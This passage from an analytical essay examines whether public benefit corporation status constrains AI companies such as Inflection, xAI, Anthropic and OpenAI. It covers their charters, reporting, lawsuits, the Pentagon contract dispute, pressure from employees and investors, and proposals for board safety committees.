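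Yet Inflection was in trouble before Microsoft made its offers. Suleyman had told Bloomberg after Pi's launch that the company had not found an effective business model. Pi's share of visits was broadly flat in early 2024 while many rivals grew, and the CMA found that Inflection would have struggled to win customers from them. None of the potential business customers the CMA consulted identified anything that made Inflection's models more attractive than those of established competitors. A public-benefit clause does not bring in revenue, and no public evidence shows that the board turned down an option that would have served the public better.

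Inflection's commercial weakness probably explains the deal, so the deal provides little evidence of how the directors would have treated the mission if Pi had been profitable. But Microsoft could have made the same offers to the staff of a thriving PBC, and PBC status would not have given the board any more power to keep them.

### Inflection since the deal

Robison described Pi in March 2024 as "soon-to-be-extinct", but Inflection kept it running. Axios' *Inflection caps its Pi chatbot amid enterprise pivot* (2024) reported that the company limited free use in August 2024 to save computing power. Meanwhile, Inflection sold access to its models and offered versions that companies could run on their own systems, including one for a wealth-management business.

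White, the chief executive, says the status had some influence. In Tech Brew's *Inflection's CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025), he called keeping Pi partly "the execution of the public benefit corp" and said the board supported decisions such as offering it free. He also said Inflection learns from how people use Pi, a commercial reason that alone might have led an ordinary company to keep it. White added that the status gives people a way to ask why they should trust the company not to "abandon us".

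Inflection has since returned to consumer products. On July 21, 2026, Inflection AI (2026) launched Pi Journeys, which helps people through changes such as becoming a parent or switching careers, along with an updated Pi. The announcement calls the company a public benefit corporation and repeats the main phrase of its 2023 purpose. But seven months earlier, Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) had described its "public benefit mission" as creating human-centred models that combine emotional and raw intelligence. The difference may only be loose wording, but an outsider cannot check whether the legal purpose has changed without seeing the charter. The company's own description also doesn't prove that it still has the status, since xAI's court papers kept using the label for a year after it stopped being true.

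## How common is the form among AI companies, and does it constrain them?

Few AI companies are benefit corporations. The Information checked the 96 US-incorporated startups in its Generative AI Database and found that only four were nonprofits or benefit corporations. It named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as the well-known exceptions. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI at the time, so probably at most three of the 96 were benefit corporations.

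The Information very likely made its count between late December 2023, when the press first reported xAI's status, and August 2025, when the public learned that xAI had given it up. If it counted after early May 2024, one of the four had probably already given up that status.

No newer count seems to exist, and making one would be slow. The Grunin Center confirmed close to 7,000 benefit corporations, in all industries, in the 13 jurisdictions whose public records allowed it. More than 3,000 were in Colorado, but only about 1,000 of those were in good standing in April 2026. The center could find no comprehensive public list for 16 other states, including Delaware and Nevada, so anyone counting AI companies in those states has to look them up one by one.

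Andrew Harper, a corporate lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Information that most startups avoid such structures because they "create friction for investors". OpenAI, by contrast, became a PBC to reduce that friction, since the form was more conventional than its previous structure, which capped what investors could earn. In *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* (2024), the company argued that investors now needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

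### Which AI companies hold the status?

The form is rare, but two of the leading American developers use it. The known adopters include:

- Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, confirms that it is a Delaware PBC. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long term.
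- OpenAI Group PBC, OpenAI's business arm, a Delaware PBC since October 2025. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity.
- Inflection AI, which still called itself a PBC in July 2026 and promises to improve human well-being and productivity.
- Goodfire, a San Francisco company that studies how AI models work internally. Goodfire has described itself as a PBC "dedicated to advancing humanity's understanding of advanced AI systems", and an investor, Salesforce Ventures, also calls it one.
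- Thinking Machines Lab, founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. eWeek reported that she set it up as a PBC. According to Lightspeed's *Thinking Machines*, an investor's page, its mission is to give everyone the knowledge and tools to make AI serve their own needs.

Official documents confirm the benefit-corporation status of Anthropic and OpenAI. For the three smaller companies, the evidence comes from the companies themselves, journalists and investors. Such sources can keep describing a company as a benefit corporation after the status ends, as happened with xAI.

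The mission on a company's website may also differ from the purpose in its charter, and the company can change either. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, looked at copies of Anthropic's charter that a researcher had obtained from Delaware. In the 2021 version, Anthropic promised AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and later versions are worded differently. Both wordings are so broad that it is hard to think of a product they would rule out.

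### What Anthropic and OpenAI add

Anthropic and OpenAI have both added controls that PBC law does not require. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that they can overrule the trust if employees side with them. At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes every director of the PBC, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. OpenAI has also promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or mission. These added controls make it hard to judge the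 effect of PBC status alone from either company's conduct. If Anthropic turns down money for the public's sake, the trust may be the reason. But if even these controls fail, a company with only PBC status is unlikely to do better.

### Reports and lawsuits

Checking how many benefit corporations publish the reports they owe would be one test of the form, but a representative sample is hard to draw without public lists. Even with such a sample, the result would mean little in Delaware, because an outsider cannot tell whether a company sent its report privately to stockholders or never produced one. The Grunin Center concludes that civil society lacks the data to monitor whether smaller PBCs live up to their charters.

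AI companies have reported little about their public benefit. xAI published no report while it was a benefit corporation, and none from Inflection has been found. OpenAI promised the two attorneys general that its PBC would publish a report on its mission at least once a year, which is more than Delaware requires. But the Grunin Center points out that the promise doesn't require specific metrics, a method for choosing them or an outside benchmark. OpenAI could therefore keep the promise by publishing whatever figures it chooses.

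According to Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, nobody has ever reported an enforcement suit against a public benefit corporation (PBC) in Delaware. PBCs may be keeping their promises, but more likely the few people who can sue have no reason to. Venture capitalists are especially unlikely to sue. Weiss explains that they depend on a reputation for being friendly to founders, and that some hesitate to criticise founders even in board meetings.

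Far more people could sue Anthropic after it listed on the stock market in November 2026. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by then, according to Mowshowitz, so the 2 percent stake that plaintiffs had needed was worth billions. Under Delaware's rule for listed companies, $2 million of stock is now enough. A pension fund or a few wealthy activists could qualify, although they would still have to overcome Delaware's lenient standard for directors.

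Public officials have had more success than shareholders, but they relied on nonprofit law rather than PBC law. The attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI because they supervise nonprofits, and a nonprofit controlled the business. The Grunin Center expects attorneys general to play a larger role as PBCs such as Anthropic grow. That seems doubtful for Anthropic, since it has no nonprofit parent and Delaware's PBC rules let only stockholders sue. The center also warns that smaller companies are unlikely to attract such scrutiny.

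### Two PBCs and one Pentagon contract

In early 2026 the Pentagon put similar contract terms to Anthropic and OpenAI, allowing an unusually direct comparison of two PBCs. Anthropic wanted protections against the use of its AI for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The talks collapsed, and the government designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security. OpenAI then signed a deal that it said had stronger guardrails than the one Anthropic had been negotiating.

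The Grunin Center concludes that the benefit-corporation form "did not function as a governance constraint" in this case. That is right in the sense that the status did not dictate either board's choice. Both boards could defend their choices as benefiting humanity. OpenAI, for example, argued that a good future requires AI companies to work closely with government.

Benefit-corporation status could still have helped Anthropic refuse the contract by protecting its directors from investors who wanted it. An ordinary company's board would have had a decent defence too, because refusing turned out to be popular. Removals of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 percent after OpenAI's deal, and Claude became the most downloaded AI app.

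### Does financial pressure win whatever the structure?

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque 2026), a study for the AI Now Institute, compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Google, an ordinary corporation. All three say they want to benefit humanity, but the study finds that all three resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest". It suggests this is because AI is expensive, and a company that must keep raising money to train and run its models has to satisfy its funders. If companies with such different structures behave alike, structure probably has little influence on what they do.

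"Any" is too strong, since Anthropic lost a government customer in its dispute with the Pentagon and could hardly have counted on the downloads that followed. The sample is also small and comes from the most capital-intensive part of the industry. A startup that needs $20 million may find it easier to protect its mission than one that needs $20 billion. Even so, the public can't rely on a structure that usually gives way under financial pressure.

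Lévesque expects stock-market listings to increase the pressure, according to *Coming Soon* (2026), AI Now's announcement of the study. But listings also allow shareholder activism and bring stricter accountability under securities law. Weiss notes that managers who mislead investors about how they balance safety against profit may commit securities fraud. A listed PBC may therefore face more legal risk for exaggerating its commitment to the public than for neglecting the public.

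The opinion piece in Basis Point Insight is harsher, calling the structuring of AI companies as PBCs a "wildly successful form of ethics-washing". On this view, the label lets companies look responsible to regulators and the public without changing what they do. But if the label were so valuable and so easy to adopt, more than a handful of startups would presumably have adopted it.

The charge is more convincing against famous companies. Weiss observes that a startup that merely professes a public mission may get much of the reputational benefit while avoiding many of the burdens. xAI kept some of that benefit for more than a year after it gave up benefit-corporation status.

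### Pressure from employees and suppliers

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, published in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2025, offers a different diagnosis. The title borrows a term from Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who describe how listed companies lose their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a clean company, planning to raise profits by letting it pollute. Each small shareholder knows that their own decision will not settle the outcome, so they feel little responsibility for it and sell. Boards that fear such a bid raise profits first, also by polluting. The usual remedy is to protect the board from shareholders.

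*Amoral Drift* argues that AI startups have left themselves exposed to pressure for profit from employees and suppliers. Startups are short of cash, so they pay engineers, and sometimes the companies that provide computing power, partly in shares. These "superstakeholders" want profit as much as any investor does, and they can cripple the company by quitting or cutting off its computing power.

The main example is OpenAI, whose nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The directors had full legal control and owed no duty to maximise profit. Fan and Nguyen recount that nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Employees had a lot of money at stake. Investors were pulling out of plans to buy their shares, and a sale the following February valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the previous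 year.

The motives at OpenAI were probably more mixed than this account suggests. Stokel-Walker cites an independent review which found that the firing resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concern about safety. Employees may have been defending a leader they believed in as well as their shares. Inflection is a clearer example of the power *Amoral Drift* describes, since its staff could take their know-how to Microsoft whatever the board decided. Benefit-corporation law does not protect against this kind of pressure because it places duties only on directors, not on employees.

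Anthropic has since given its employees a formal vote on certain limited matters, through a class of shares described in its prospectus. This is presumably how they could help the founders overrule the trust. Whether this protects the mission depends on what the employees want, and many of them will own valuable stock.

*Amoral Drift* considers tying employees' shares to safety results, so that employees would receive fewer if the company caused accidents. But safety is hard to measure, and some harms would appear only years after the employees had been paid.

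### A mandatory safety committee

Fan and Nguyen propose changing corporate law to require a board-level AI Safety Committee at AI startups. This would make particular directors responsible for safety, which benefit-corporation law leaves to the whole board in very general terms.

Anthropic and OpenAI show why that could help. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in Anthropic's prospectus explicitly requiring management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. OpenAI already has a safety committee with the power to stop a release, but under the company's framework the chief executive or a delegate normally decides whether a model is safe enough, so the committee has to be willing to overrule that decision.

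A legal requirement would not make directors willing to enforce the mission. Weiss argues that outside directors often know less about the technology than the founders do, and that even well-meaning directors may give in when the company depends on an investor's money or a partner's computers. Tallarita, writing in ProMarket about Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, argues that to keep the board itself to the mission, companies should publish as much as listed companies do and give outsiders both the power and a strong incentive to enforce the promise. A committee chosen by the board it is supposed to restrain does not meet that standard, though one that had to publish its objections would come closer.

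### The case for the form

Supporters of the form argue that it legally protects directors who put the public ahead of profit. Weiss thinks that ordinary Delaware law already gives directors most of that protection, because they can say that unsafe AI is bad for business in the long run, and courts rarely second-guess them. A company can also ask investors to agree in advance not to bring certain claims. Weiss concludes that alternative legal forms offer "at best, marginal additional value".

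The extra legal protection that PBC status gives directors could matter a great deal when a company is for sale. Once the board of an ordinary Delaware company decides to sell it for cash, its shareholders can no longer gain from any profits that safety might bring later, and directors generally may not weigh other people's interests. Suppose one buyer offers $11 billion and would dismiss the safety team, while another offers $10 billion and would keep it. An ordinary board would face strong legal pressure to take the higher offer, but a PBC's board could defend taking the lower one if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in the choice and did not act irrationally.

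PBC status also lets directors say openly when they put other interests ahead of shareholders'. Some scholars think the duty to maximise shareholders' wealth is practically unenforceable against directors of ordinary companies unless they openly admit to doing this.

The drawbacks of PBC status fall mainly on companies that investors have never heard of. Weiss regards a PBC as less off-putting than more exotic structures, but a venture capital firm meets dozens of startups for each investment it makes, and anything unusual can be a reason to move on. Celebrated founders face much less risk of being passed over. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that PBC status could lead some investors to discount Anthropic's stock, yet the company had no trouble raising enormous sums.

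This also weakens the argument that the status is a useful signal to recruits and investors. A signal is informative only if insincere companies would be reluctant to send it. An unknown startup that becomes a PBC risks losing funding, so its choice reveals something about its founders. A company that investors are competing to fund risks little by taking the status, and xAI gave it up within about a year without any visible penalty. Weiss therefore advises policymakers to find out who controls a company's decisions and money rather than rely on its legal form.
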